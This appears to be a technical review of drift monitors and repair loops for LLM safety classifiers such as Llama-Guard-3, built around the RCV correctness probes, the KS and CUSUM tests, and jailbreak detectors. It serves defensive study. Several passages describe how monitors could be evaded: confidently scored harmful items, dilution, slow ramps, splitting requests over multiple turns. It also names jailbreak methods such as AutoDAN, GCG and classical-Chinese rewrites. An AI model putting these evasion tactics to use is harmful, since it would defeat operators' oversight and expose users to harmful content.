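In the experiments, each time step provided one true label and 15 unlabelled items. A question-answering LLM began to receive harder questions, and its average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The combined method, which used both true and synthetic labels, raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for a method that used only the true labels. In an image classification test, the error passed the limit at step 600, and the two methods raised alarms at about steps 760 and 800. A method without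 any true labels raised no alarm during the test. Most of the benefit over that method therefore came from the true labels, and the synthetic labels made the alarm somewhat earlier.

The same correction would work with RCV's error estimates in place of the judge's labels. In the new harm category example, the probe estimated an error rate of 6.8% for SAFE verdicts when the true rate was 10.8%. Among 400 randomly chosen SAFE verdicts, annotators would find about 43 errors where the probe predicted 27. Adding this difference of 4 percentage points to the probe's estimate would give the true rate. The standard error would be about 1.4 points, only slightly smaller than the 1.6 points from the labelled sample alone.

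Sandoval and Topcu did not test this combination. Under RCV, the operator collects new labels only after an alarm, so if a campaign leaves the counters unchanged, the operator won't collect the labels that could expose it.

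## How soon are simulated attack campaigns detected?

Counting low correctness scores helps with monitoring only if the count rises before much harmful material gets through. Sandoval and Topcu measured how soon this happens by mixing simulated attack campaigns into clean traffic, with Llama-Guard-3 as the classifier and all items taken from WildGuardMix.

### The injection experiment

Each campaign consists of items from one harm category that was excluded from the probes' training and calibration data. The ten categories are cyberattacks, defamation, disinformation, fraud, material harm from misinformation, mental health, sensitive information, stereotypes, toxic language and violence. After the run-in of 2,000 clean items, the probability that an arriving item belongs to the campaign rises linearly from zero to 0.30 over the next 19,000 items. Sandoval and Topcu ran each category with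 ten random seeds, for 100 runs in total.

In these simulated attacks, no adversary chooses the injected items or reacts to the monitor. The categories are new to the probes, but Llama-Guard-3 may have learned to recognise much of this material during its own training.

Not everything in a campaign is harmful, and the judge labelled part of every campaign safe. Rao and colleagues paired the synthetic prompts in WildGuardMix with both a compliant response and a refusal, and a refusal is usually safe under the operator's policy.

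The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs. At the first alarm, the median share of campaign items in the traffic was 0.115, and category medians ranged from 0.063 to 0.158. Every first alarm came from the SAFE group, as expected, because all ten campaigns mainly caused the classifier to miss unsafe items.

No natural category in the data causes more over-blocking than misses, so Sandoval and Topcu constructed two campaigns to test the UNSAFE group. Both consist of items that the classifier blocks but that are labeled safe, by the judge in one campaign and by the dataset's human annotators in the other. Each campaign triggered an alarm in all 10 runs, always in the UNSAFE group and at a median share of 0.057.

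These two campaigns are much easier to detect than a natural one because the classifier marks every item in them UNSAFE, contradicting the labels used to select the item, and the UNSAFE group is usually small. If the classifier normally blocks 200 of every 1,000 items, a campaign that makes up 5.7% of all items accounts for 57 of about 246 blocked items, or 23%. The result shows that the UNSAFE counters work, but not how soon they would detect a new harmless topic that the classifier blocks only some of the time.

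### How much gets through before the alarm?

The campaign's share at the first alarm depends on the ramp, so the number of campaign items up to that point is more informative. Sandoval and Topcu report only the shares, so this report calculates the counts below from their schedule. The campaign reaches a share r after 19,000 × r / 0.30 total items, and its average share up to that point is r / 2. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of campaign items so far, about 31,700 × r².

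| Campaigns | Median share at first alarm | Items since the ramp began | Campaign items so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest harm category | 0.063 | 4,000 | 130 |
| All ten harm categories | 0.115 | 7,300 | 420 |
| Slowest harm category | 0.158 | 10,000 | 790 |
| Constructed over-blocking | 0.057 | 3,600 | 100 |

The number of campaign items that arrive before the median alarm grows with the square of the share. The slowest category's share is two and a half times the fastest's, so about six times as many campaign items arrive before its median alarm.

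The number of missed unsafe items is harder to calculate because Sandoval and Topcu give "slip-past rates" of 0.105 to 0.409 for the ten campaigns but don't state the denominator. If the rate is a share of all campaign items, the classifier would have passed roughly 44 to 172 unsafe items. If it is a share of the unsafe items only, and half of the campaign is unsafe, the range is 22 to 86. Both ranges use the median exposure of 420 items for every category, although campaigns with more misses probably trigger earlier alarms. Fewer unsafe items would reach users, because RCV reverses some of the wrong verdicts.

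An operator might also learn of the alarm later than reported, because the monitor's settings include an "observation chunk" of 2,000 items. The reported median doesn't fall at the end of a chunk, so it probably marks the item at which the evidence crossed the threshold. If a live system processed its traffic in chunks of that size, an alarm at item 7,300 would reach the operator at item 8,000, after about 505 campaign items instead of 420.

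### False alarms on clean traffic

Sandoval and Topcu also ran the monitor 90 times without a campaign. It raised 14 false alarms, a rate of 15.6% per 19,000 items (95% confidence interval 8.8% to 24.7%), which is within the 30% they had allowed. An operator with 19,000 items a day would get a false alarm about every six days, and each would require a round of labelling.

The interval understates the true uncertainty because the 90 runs are re-seedings of one composed stream, not independent samples of traffic. Sandoval and Topcu also used 30 of the runs when choosing the monitor's settings, but the other 60 produced 10 false alarms, a similar rate of 16.7%.

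The clean traffic is also less varied than a real application's. Each clean stream has 21,000 items drawn from part of a pool of about 10,000, so items must repeat. The real users' prompts in WildGuardMix come without responses, so the prompt-response pairs in the streams are synthetic. Rao and colleagues also balanced the dataset between harmful and harmless prompts and between direct and disguised ones, whereas real traffic has a different mix.

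False alarms may account for a few of the 100 detections. If they occur at a steady rate, about 6% of clean runs would raise one within the first 7,300 items. That is too few to explain alarms in all 100 runs, but it could make the monitor seem to detect attacks slightly sooner than it does.

### Would the confidence score have done as well?

Sandoval and Topcu compared their monitor with two that use the classifier's confidence score. For the first, they adapted average thresholded confidence (ATC) by feeding its low-confidence events into the sequential test that RCV uses. The second uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test to compare recent scores with earlier ones.

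The KS test compares the shares of earlier and recent scores that are at or below a value x. Its statistic is the largest difference between the two shares across all values of x. If 90% of the earlier scores and 80% of the recent ones are below 0.1, the statistic is at least 0.10. The test needs no labels and responds to any change in the distribution of scores.

All three monitors had the same false-alarm allowance of 30% per stream.

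| Monitor | Campaigns detected (of 100) | Median share at first alarm | Middle half of runs | False alarms (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCV counters | 100 | 0.115 | 0.094–0.137 | 14 |
| KS test on the score | 100 | 0.134 | 0.134–0.174 | 0 |
| ATC on the score | not reported | not reported | not reported | 90 |

The KS test also detected every campaign. By the calculation above, its median alarm came about 1,200 items after RCV's, when the campaign had delivered about 570 items, compared with 420 at RCV's median alarm. But the KS test raised no false alarms. Lowering its threshold would use some of its unused false-alarm allowance and probably make its alarms earlier. RCV's earlier median therefore doesn't show that RCV is more sensitive at an equal false-alarm rate.

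The KS result is compatible with the earlier finding that the score identifies few of Llama-Guard-3's misses, because a monitor can detect a campaign without finding individual misses. A campaign also contains items that the classifier blocks or is unsure about, and these change the distribution of scores even if every missed item has a confident SAFE score. The strong result also agrees with older work on images. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) found that the best way to detect shifts was to reduce the data with an already trained classifier and then run a two-sample test, such as the KS test.

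ATC failed because the share of low-confidence items was 6.1% in its calibration sample but 7.3% in the rest of the clean traffic, and its threshold left no room for that difference. If the sample was the 2,000-item run-in, the gap is about two standard errors, which can happen by chance. Since all 90 runs came from one composed stream, the 90 false alarms may reflect a single unlucky calibration. With a stricter allowance of 5% and thresholds set by the same simulation method, ATC raised only 8 false alarms. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the fragility of a short run-in than about ATC itself.

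**The type of test.** RCV and the KS monitor differ in how they accumulate evidence as well as in what they measure. RCV adds up small amounts of evidence over many items, while the KS monitor looks at a window of recent scores. Suppose a share r of the window comes from a campaign, and D is the KS distance between campaign scores and ordinary ones. The expected difference between the window and ordinary traffic is then

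(1 − r)·F_ordinary + r·F_campaign − F_ordinary = r·(F_campaign − F_ordinary),

where F is the share of scores at or below a given value. Its largest size is r × D. With r = 0.10 and D = 0.6, this is only 0.06. In a comparison of 100 recent scores with 500 earlier ones, chance alone produces a statistic of about 0.15 or more one time in 20. A short window can thus miss a small campaign however long it continues.

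Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compared a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, the kind RCV uses, with a KS test that had a window of 100. Both were run on the same simulated scores, which imitated those of DeBERTa, a small classifier. When each campaign made up a constant 12% of the traffic, the CUSUM test detected every campaign, after an average of 88 items. The KS test detected 55% of them, after an average of 1,421 items. Their false-alarm rates were similar, at 6% and 8%.

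RCV's small lead over the KS monitor could therefore come entirely from its sequential test. Sandoval and Topcu would have to run the same counters on their score-only probe, already trained for the correction experiments, to isolate what the hidden states contribute. ATC came closest to this comparison, but its threshold failed.

Leong also monitored hidden states directly, without a correctness probe, using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar recent hidden states are to one another with how similar they are to earlier ones. Across four classifiers, including Llama-Guard-3, this method detected all 120 abrupt shifts in the first full window of 100 items. Its false-alarm rate for Llama-Guard-3 was 10%, measured on only 30 clean windows. An operator who only needs to detect a change in hidden states can use this method without collecting thousands of correctness labels.

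The correctness probe should help in a different way, by making the alarm depend on changes associated with errors. Amoukou and colleagues point out that ordinary shift tests can't tell these changes from harmless ones. Monitors tied to harm can also detect changes that general monitors miss. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports shifts in online comments that affected signals of harm and model error but did not trigger a monitor of overall wording, although some of those signals relied on labels.

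Sandoval and Topcu's experiment doesn't test this advantage, since every campaign caused errors. A campaign of unfamiliar but correctly classified items would show whether RCV avoids raising an alarm when the KS test raises one. RCV's alarms also indicate the direction of the errors, which the KS test's alarms don't. RCV's alarm came from the correct verdict group in all 120 campaign runs, including the constructed ones.

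Sandoval and Topcu describe their monitor as competitive with the KS test rather than better, and say that either alarm could start the same repair process. They argue that the probe is useful because an operator can retrain it after an alarm without changing the classifier. That is a good reason to have a probe but not to use it for detection, since an operator could run the KS test on the score and keep the probe for correction and repair.

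### Campaigns that the simulation leaves out

The simulated campaigns grow until the monitor detects them, but a real one could stay small. In the previous section's example, 5% of SAFE verdicts normally had low scores, and evidence of a campaign built up only when that share exceeded 6.4%. If 40% of a campaign's SAFE verdicts have low scores, the campaign has to supply 4% of all SAFE verdicts to reach that level. A campaign that stayed at 3% would trigger an alarm only by chance. With 15,200 SAFE verdicts per 19,000 items, it would get about 456 items past the classifier in every 19,000.

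A slower ramp has a similar effect. A campaign on the study's ramp has delivered about 50 items when it reaches a 4% share, but one on a ramp ten times as long has delivered about 500 by the time the evidence starts to build. Real attacks can develop slowly. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), the miss rate of a fixed jailbreak detector rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

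**Concealed and mixed campaigns.** An adversary who knew about the monitor could look for harmful items that the probe scores above 0.95, which would not count as events, or send harmless items with high scores to dilute the low ones. Sandoval and Topcu injected one category at a time and did not test either tactic. Several small campaigns at once might be easier to detect, since their events would add up in the same counters, but each could be too small for an operator to recognise in a sample of recent traffic. When Sandoval and Topcu ran campaigns one after another, two of the later ones raised no alarm.

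**Other languages and longer conversations.** Both the campaigns and the ordinary traffic are single exchanges in English. Leong's results suggest that language affects how soon a score monitor responds. In tests that switched abruptly from harmless prompts to shifted ones, the KS monitor on Llama-Guard-3 needed an average of 28 prompts to detect harmful requests with machine-optimised suffixes, but 94 to detect prompts in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore. The comparison is imprecise because some of the Singlish examples had turned into refusals when a model rewrote them. In a multi-turn conversation, an attacker could also spread a harmful request over several messages that each look harmless on their own.

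The clean runs contain no new topics, so the measured false-alarm rate doesn't account for ordinary changes in what users ask about. Leong combined harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and multi-turn chats, and scored them with DeBERTa. The KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, then fell to 2.6% after recalibration on a representative sample. In two runs of a CUSUM test on the mixed traffic, the false-alarm rate was near 100% in one and almost unchanged at 6.6% in the other. Operators would therefore need to measure either monitor's false-alarm rate on their own traffic.

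## What happens after a drift alarm?

An alarm from RCV's counters doesn't show whether the classifier is making more mistakes, so the operator has to label some of the new traffic. Sandoval and Topcu use those labels to refit the probes, and they fine-tune the classifier only if refitting fails. They tested this maintenance loop with the same classifier, dataset and ten harm categories as in the detection experiment. Ten random seeds per category gave 100 episodes, each running from an alarm to a repair or a failure.

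### The audit and the acceptance test

When the alarm occurs, the loop records the campaign's current share of the traffic and keeps that share in every later sample. A live operator wouldn't know which items belong to a campaign, but a random sample of recent traffic would have roughly the right mix. The loop then follows four steps.

1. The operator labels 300 items that played no part in fitting the current probes. This is the audit.
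2. Some of these labels go to training the probes and the rest to calibrating them.
3. The operator tests the refitted probes on another 300 labelled items. They pass if the corrected verdicts have a recall no more than 5 percentage points below the level before the drift, and an over-block rate no more than 5 points above it.
4. If they fail, the operator labels 300 more items and tries again, up to four times. After a fourth failure, the episode escalates to fine-tuning.

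All four attempts use the same 300 test items. A repair at the first audit therefore requires 600 labels, and an escalation requires 1,500 before any fine-tuning begins.

The test measures performance at the campaign's share of traffic when the alarm occurred, but a real campaign could keep growing while annotators work. Suppose 18% of ordinary items and half of campaign items are unsafe, and the refitted system has a recall of 0.81 on ordinary items and 0.65 on campaign items. In the detection experiment, the campaign's median share at first alarm was 11.5% of traffic. At that share, overall recall is about 0.77, and the system passes if the standard before the drift was 0.81. If the campaign grows to 30% of traffic, recall falls to about 0.72, and the system would fail by the same standard.

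### How many episodes ended in a repair?

The refitted probes passed in 79 of the 100 episodes, 64 of them at the first audit. The median number of labels used was 600 and the mean was 870. Fraud was the easiest category, with all ten episodes repaired, while six episodes were repaired in each of the disinformation and sensitive information categories.

Sandoval and Topcu then reran the 100 episodes without the limit of four audits, labelling more items until the dataset ran out. This time 87 episodes passed, seven of them only after 1,500 to 3,600 audit labels. The other 13 never passed, even with 1,817 to 3,720 labels. Their median change in recall from the first audit to the last was zero, so for most of them more labels of the same kind didn't help.

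The rerun drew different audit items, so it also shows how much chance affects the outcome. Within the original limit of 1,200 audit labels, 80 episodes passed, one more than before, but nine episodes had a different result. Five that had failed now passed, and four that had passed now failed or needed more labels than the limit allowed.

### Did the repairs improve anything?

An episode counts as repaired if the refitted probes pass the test, whether or not they do better than the old ones. Sandoval and Topcu ran both sets of probes on the same test items. Recall rose in 44 of the 79 repaired episodes, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8. The median change was +1.4 points, which is one more unsafe item caught in a test set with 72 unsafe items. Over-blocking hardly changed; every difference was between −1.3 and +0.9 points.

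The paper doesn't report how often the old probes would have passed, but its results imply a minimum for recall. In 35 of the 79 repairs, recall stayed the same or fell, so the old probes did at least as well as the new ones, which passed. The old probes therefore met the recall requirement in at least those 35 repairs. They almost certainly met the over-blocking requirement too, since the share of safe items they blocked was never more than 1.3 percentage points above the new probes' share.

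The true number is probably higher. The old probes' median recall was 0.792 in the repaired episodes and 0.706 in the escalated ones. The paper gives the exact standard for only one episode, in which recall before the drift was 0.811 and the minimum recall was therefore 0.761. If the other episodes had similar minimums, the old probes would have met them in more than half of the repaired episodes.

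This is consistent with the detection results, because the monitor often raises its alarm before a campaign has reduced overall recall much. But it means that the 79 repairs can't all be counted as recoveries from a failure. An operator could use fewer labels by testing the old probes first and starting an audit only if they fail.

Recall depends only on the unsafe items, and a 300-item test set may include few of them. One test set had 47, so each one missed lowered recall by 2.1 points. Sandoval and Topcu estimate the standard error of measured recall at 3 to 7 points, about as large as the 5-point tolerance.

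With 47 unsafe items and a minimum recall of 0.761, the system has to catch at least 36 to pass. It would fail about one time in six if its true recall were still 0.811, and pass about one time in four if its true recall had dropped ten points to 0.711. Reducing the standard error to 1.5 points would take about 700 unsafe items, which means labelling about 3,500 items if a fifth of the traffic is unsafe.

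Reusing the same test items for all four attempts adds to the problem. If the items happen to be unusually hard, every attempt is more likely to fail, and the operator may wrongly conclude that the probes can't be repaired.

### The one fine-tune

Sandoval and Topcu carried out the fine-tuning step for only one of the escalated episodes, a disinformation campaign. In that episode, 13 audits had used all 3,720 available labels, and recall on the test items had started and ended at 0.726. They fine-tuned Llama-Guard-3 on 480 of the labelled items, with five random seeds, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

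Fine-tuning raised the classifier's own recall by an average of 6.3 points, from 0.763 to 0.825, but it also increased over-blocking. The probes were then refitted to the fine-tuned model, and the combinations were compared on a set of 2,820 items and a new test set of 300. To pass, a system needed a recall of at least 0.761 and an over-block rate of at most 0.069. The recall and over-block figures in the table come from the larger set.

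| System | Recall | Over-block rate | Larger set | 300-item test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier alone | 0.764 | 0.047 | passed | failed |
| Original classifier, refitted probes | 0.784 | 0.033 | passed | failed |
| Fine-tuned classifier alone | 0.803–0.852 | 0.065–0.085 | failed for 4 of 5 seeds | passed for 4 of 5 seeds |
| Fine-tuned classifier, refitted probes | 0.792 | 0.033 | passed for all 5 seeds | passed for 4 of 5 seeds |

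The probes brought over-blocking back under the limit but lost some of the recall that fine-tuning had added. They also reduced the standard deviation of recall across seeds from 1.9 points to 0.4.

But the original classifier also passed on the larger set, both with refitted probes and without probes. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that the experiment doesn't establish that fine-tuning was necessary. On the 300-item test, the original classifier with probes failed by one item. It caught 35 of the 47 unsafe items and needed 36.

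With refitted probes in both cases, fine-tuning raised recall on the larger set by less than one percentage point, or about five of the 573 unsafe items. It did little harm on 1,290 items from outside the episode, where the number of correct verdicts changed by between −4 and +1, depending on the seed.

This episode was among the 13 that didn't pass at any audit size, so it should have been one of the clearest cases for changing the classifier. Some of the other escalations may be false failures too. Scoring all 21 on larger test sets would show how many, and wouldn't require fine-tuning.

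### One campaign after another

A deployed classifier would face more than one campaign. Sandoval and Topcu ran five chains in which a new campaign began after each repair. Once the probes had passed, they added the campaign to the reference traffic, the mix the monitor treats as normal, at the share of traffic it had when the alarm occurred. They then recalibrated the monitor on the updated mix.

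| Campaigns repaired, in order | How the chain ended | Attack share of the final reference traffic | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health, sensitive information, cyberattacks, stereotypes | Fraud raised no alarm | 54% | 2,700 |
| Disinformation, fraud, violence | Material harm raised no alarm | 43% | 1,800 |
| Toxic language, defamation, material harm | Violence escalated | 38% | 3,300 |
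| Material harm, sensitive information | Fraud escalated | 32% | 3,000 |
| None | Stereotypes escalated | 0% | 1,500 |

The chains reached depths of 4, 3, 3, 2 and 0 repairs. Three ended because the probes failed the test, and two ended because a campaign raised no alarm. Those two campaigns led to no audit, so their effect on adherence is unknown. Their categories, fraud and material harm, both raised alarms when they came earlier in other chains, so the categories themselves don't explain the lack of alarms.

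**Why past attacks hide new ones.** Adding past attacks to the reference traffic raises the normal rate of low scores. In the previous section's example, 5% of SAFE verdicts had low scores in ordinary traffic and 40% did in a campaign. If past campaigns supply 40% of the SAFE verdicts in the reference traffic, the normal rate becomes

0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.19.

With 1,600 SAFE verdicts in the run-in, evidence of drift would build up only when the rate of low scores among SAFE verdicts exceeded about 0.213. Another campaign like the earlier ones would have to supply 11% of SAFE verdicts to reach that rate, compared with 4% when the reference traffic was clean. A milder campaign, with low scores on 15% of its SAFE verdicts, would raise the rate in clean traffic but lower it in this traffic, so it would never trigger an alarm, whatever its size. Refitting may make the probes more confident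 about past attacks, which would reduce this loss of sensitivity.

The alarms seem to have slowed even before the chains ended. If each campaign entered the reference traffic at its alarm share, the final shares in the table imply an average alarm share of 15 to 18%, above the 11.5% median for single campaigns.

The chains also rely on every past campaign continuing. If the earlier campaigns in the example stopped, the rate of low scores would return to 5%, but the monitor's baseline would stay at 19%. A new campaign would have to account for almost half of all SAFE verdicts before evidence of drift started to accumulate. An operator could reduce this risk by recalibrating when a campaign ends, or by keeping a second set of counters that use the original clean reference.

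The standard for accepting a repair can slip over time, because the recall and over-blocking measured in each acceptance test become the standard for the next campaign. A system that starts with a recall of 0.81 could fall to 0.76, 0.71, 0.66 and 0.61 over four repairs and pass every time. Each new standard is also measured on only 300 items, so chance errors can make the next test too strict or too lenient.

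Medical regulators face a similar problem, called bio-creep, when a series of approved updates gradually makes a product worse. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated several approval policies and found that bio-creep occurred regularly under those without error-rate guarantees. Two policies with such guarantees controlled it and could still approve most useful updates. The simplest protection for RCV would be to test every repair against the original standard as well as the latest one. The published chain results list how many labels were needed but not recall, so they don't show whether performance slipped.

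### Updating the classifier with DriftGuard

DriftGuard, a system Xin and colleagues built for online comments, updates the classifier itself when any of its five kinds of monitor raises an alarm. The monitors compare recent comments with a reference set.

- A text monitor measures how much the frequencies of short character sequences have changed.
- An identity monitor tracks attacks on people's identities, using human annotations.
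- An uncertainty monitor tracks how close the classifier's scores are to an even split between toxic and non-toxic.
- A risk monitor tracks the average toxicity score and the share of comments that the classifier flags.
- A miss monitor tracks the share of comments that are toxic but not flagged, which requires true labels.

Xin and colleagues suggest that a live system could replace the true labels with delayed reviews or disagreement between models, but they didn't test these substitutes. When they tested later years of Civil Comments, a dataset of public comments, against earlier ones, only the identity and miss monitors triggered, and both need human labels. On DynaHate, a set of hate speech examples that people wrote to fool classifiers, the uncertainty and risk monitors also triggered.

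For the update, DriftGuard selects 800 labelled examples and uses them to train DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, with LoRA. The selection favours toxic comments the model scored as harmless, harmless comments it scored as toxic, and uncertain cases. Selecting them requires labels for the whole pool, so the method needs more than 800 labels. On DynaHate, the pool had 3,000 comments, half for choosing examples and half for setting the new threshold.

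The table compares this selection with 800 random examples, balanced between toxic and non-toxic. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Dataset and update | Toxic recall | Missed toxic comments, share of all | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, none | 0.845 | 0.077 | 0.815 |
| Civil Comments, random | 0.850 | 0.050 | 0.824 |
| Civil Comments, selected | 0.878 | 0.061 | 0.833 |
| DynaHate, none | 0.711 | 0.159 | 0.557 |
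| DynaHate, random | 0.817 | 0.079 | 0.586 |
| DynaHate, selected | 0.852 | 0.081 | 0.601 |

The rows for random examples can't come from the same test comments as the other rows, because they imply a different share of toxic comments. The share of missed toxic comments equals the toxic share of the test set multiplied by one minus recall. On Civil Comments, the figures for no update and for selected examples both imply that half of the comments are toxic, while those for random examples imply a third. On DynaHate, the implied shares are 55% and 43%. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether careful selection beats random selection.

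The gain over no update is also hard to interpret, because the thresholds differ. Xin and colleagues chose each threshold to reach a recall of 0.85 where possible, using old data for the original model and new data for the updated ones. Some of the improvement in recall could come from the new threshold alone, which an operator could set without retraining. On DynaHate, the figures imply that the share of non-toxic comments flagged rose from about 63% to 71%, so much of the extra recall came from flagging more comments of both kinds. On Civil Comments, that share stayed near 21%, which is better evidence that the update helped.

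### Retraining on the classifier's own labels

Piet and colleagues tested a loop that needs human labels only at the start. Their JailbreaksOverTime dataset has about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from real chatbot users. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are simulated uses of 76 templates from a website where people shared and voted on them. For each day, they sampled ten templates, favouring those that were popular or gaining votes, and later added a harmful question to each.

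In one study, researchers fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters to detect jailbreaks, using human labels for the first month. Each week, the current detector labelled the new prompts, and they retrained it on all the data collected so far, treating its labels as correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for one that was never retrained. Retraining on true labels did no better.

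Self-training works here because the jailbreaks change slowly. The detector can recognise a slightly altered attack, train on it, and then recognise the next alteration. But if it misses an attack, it labels that attack harmless and trains on that wrong label. The table shows how often the detector caught jailbreaks when the false-alarm rate was 1%.

| Setup | No retraining | Weekly, own labels | Weekly, true labels |
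|---|---|---|---|
| One month of human labels at the start | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week of human labels at the start | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One month, training only a new final layer | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

The method in the last row is the closest to RCV, because it keeps the language model fixed and retrains only a small classifier on top. Retraining that classifier on true labels worked as well as retraining the whole model, but retraining it on its own labels was worse than not retraining at all. This supports RCV's choice to pay for labels after an alarm instead of training the probes on their own labels.

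Using only the least certain half of each week's prompts also made self-training worse, lowering the detection rate from 99.8% to 97.8%. The detector's confident labels are more often correct, so without them its mistakes make up a larger share of the training data.

The self-trained detector did badly on attacks unlike any in its data. Piet and colleagues tested it on jailbreaks generated by two automated methods, AutoDAN and GCG. Among the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, it caught 10% of those from AutoDAN and 14% of those from GCG.

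A second system therefore tests whether a suspicious prompt works as a jailbreak. If a prompt produces a harmful answer, an LLM separates the harmful question from the surrounding text. The system then puts ten other harmful questions, each about a different kind of harm, into the same text and sends the resulting prompts to a small LLM. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system labels the text a jailbreak.

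This method caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the successful GCG attacks, and falsely flagged about 1% of ordinary prompts. It is less accurate than the detector on familiar jailbreaks, and it can't find harmful requests that use no jailbreak. But it doesn't depend on the detector's output, so it could supply an audit with attacks that the classifier and its probes both miss.

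Leong tried to adapt to drift without new labels or retraining by giving more weight to old labelled items that resemble the new traffic and resetting the decision rule. The weights became unusable for three of the four classifiers with no sign of failure, so an operator using this method would need to check them before trusting the result. Compressing the hidden states to 32 numbers beforehand helped on one type of shift.

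### A loop in production

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu et al., 2025) used an alarm to trigger retraining directly. Its guard, a 137-million-parameter version of GPT-2, measures how far a prompt's hidden state lies from the average safe and unsafe states in its training data. If the hidden state is far from both, the guard treats the prompt as a possible new jailbreak and updates itself with LoRA. It needed a median of two update steps to reach its best detection rate on a new attack and kept an F1 of 85% on familiar prompts.

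This kind of alarm depends on attacks looking unusual. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that AdaptiveGuard never triggered on two new types of misinformation written as ordinary text. Its F1 on one of them, false claims about which country owns a territory, was only 18.8.

Ming and colleagues describe a loop that the security company Sangfor has run on customer traffic since April 2026. Customers and security staff report some threats. An automatic search finds other possible threats by looking for groups of at least 30 conversations whose content is far from anything in the training data. This search doesn't have the masking problem of RCV's counters, because a new topic remains unfamiliar however many past attacks the data contains. Staff then decide whether a group is a new threat, a harmless change or noise.

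Once a threat is confirmed, LLMs generate about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples related to it. The system keeps those that the current guard misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, plus some easier ones, and retrains a 1.7-billion-parameter guard from its base model on these and all earlier examples. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's manual process.

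The new guard must reach an F1 of at least 95 on the new threat and lose no more than 5 points on any earlier one. RCV's test combines the attack campaign with ordinary traffic, so good performance on the traffic can offset poor performance on the campaign. Testing the threat separately avoids this, but someone first has to identify the threat and collect examples.

Sangfor's guard also compares each version only with the previous one, so small losses could add up, though so far they haven't. The F1 on the first of six published threats, harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese, was 96.7 after the update for that threat and 96.2 after five more updates. Retraining on all the earlier examples probably helps.

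Over two months, the loop handled 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, where the LLMs couldn't generate good enough examples. After two failed rounds, the company's security staff took over.

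## Do probes still work after the model they read is updated?

A correctness probe can fail even if the traffic stays the same, because its weights were fitted to the hidden states of one model. Companies fine-tune, compress and replace their models, and each of these changes can alter the hidden state that a given text produces.

For RCV, the updates that matter are those to the classifier. Replacing the LLM that answers users changes the responses the classifier receives (traffic drift), but not the classifier's hidden state for a given item. Updating the classifier changes its hidden states and some of its verdicts, so a verdict that was wrong may now be right.

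Most of the evidence concerns probes that flag harmful prompts from the hidden states of general-purpose LLMs, not correctness probes on guard models. It shows how an update can change a linear probe's scores, but not how often RCV's scores would change in this way.

### Fine-tuning does more damage than quantization

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two LLMs, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes detected harmful prompts, personal information, high-stakes situations, or unsafe prompts among similar safe ones. Duan froze the probes, updated the models in up to 12 ways, and retested the probes on the updated models. With six layers and five random seeds, this gave 2,520 comparisons.

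Some updates quantized the model, which means storing its numbers at lower precision. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains added weights, or with QLoRA, which does the same on top of a quantized model.

| Update | Comparisons | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 8 or 4 bits (bitsandbytes) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
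| Quantization of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, added weights kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, added weights merged into the model | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

How well probes held up also depended on their task. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 57% of comparisons for personal information and 36% for harmful prompts, but in only 8% for telling unsafe prompts from safe lookalikes. In a smaller check of 12 comparisons, AUROC fell more for probes on the LLM's responses (0.082) than for probes on the prompts (0.030). RCV's probes use hidden states that the classifier computes after processing both the prompt and the response.

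The information that probes use usually remains in the model after an update. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) gives similar evidence for probes that detect true statements. On the OLMo-3 models, probes refitted after post-training made fewer errors than probes on the base model, whatever the number of training labels.

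If the new model's hidden states still contain the information but the probe's weights no longer align with it, an operator can try to undo the change. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fitted a map A that converts a new hidden state Z into an approximation of the old one. The frozen probe then receives A·Z instead of Z. The probe needed repair in 111 of 216 comparisons, and this realignment repaired it in all 111.

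Duan counted a probe as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose back above 0.70. This standard is lenient, but the typical recovery was nearly complete. The probes for harmful prompts had an AUROC of 0.951 before the update and 0.954 to 0.958 after the repair. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of hidden states made the probes worse, so the repair depended on real correspondences between the two models.

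### A good ranking with a broken threshold

Shifting all of a probe's scores by the same amount doesn't change its AUROC. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 0 for benign prompts and 2.8 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign prompts. The table shows what happens if an update raises or lowers every score by 1 while the threshold stays fixed.

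| Change in every score | AUROC | Benign prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.976 | 1.0% | 68% |
| +1 | 0.976 | 9.2% | 93% |
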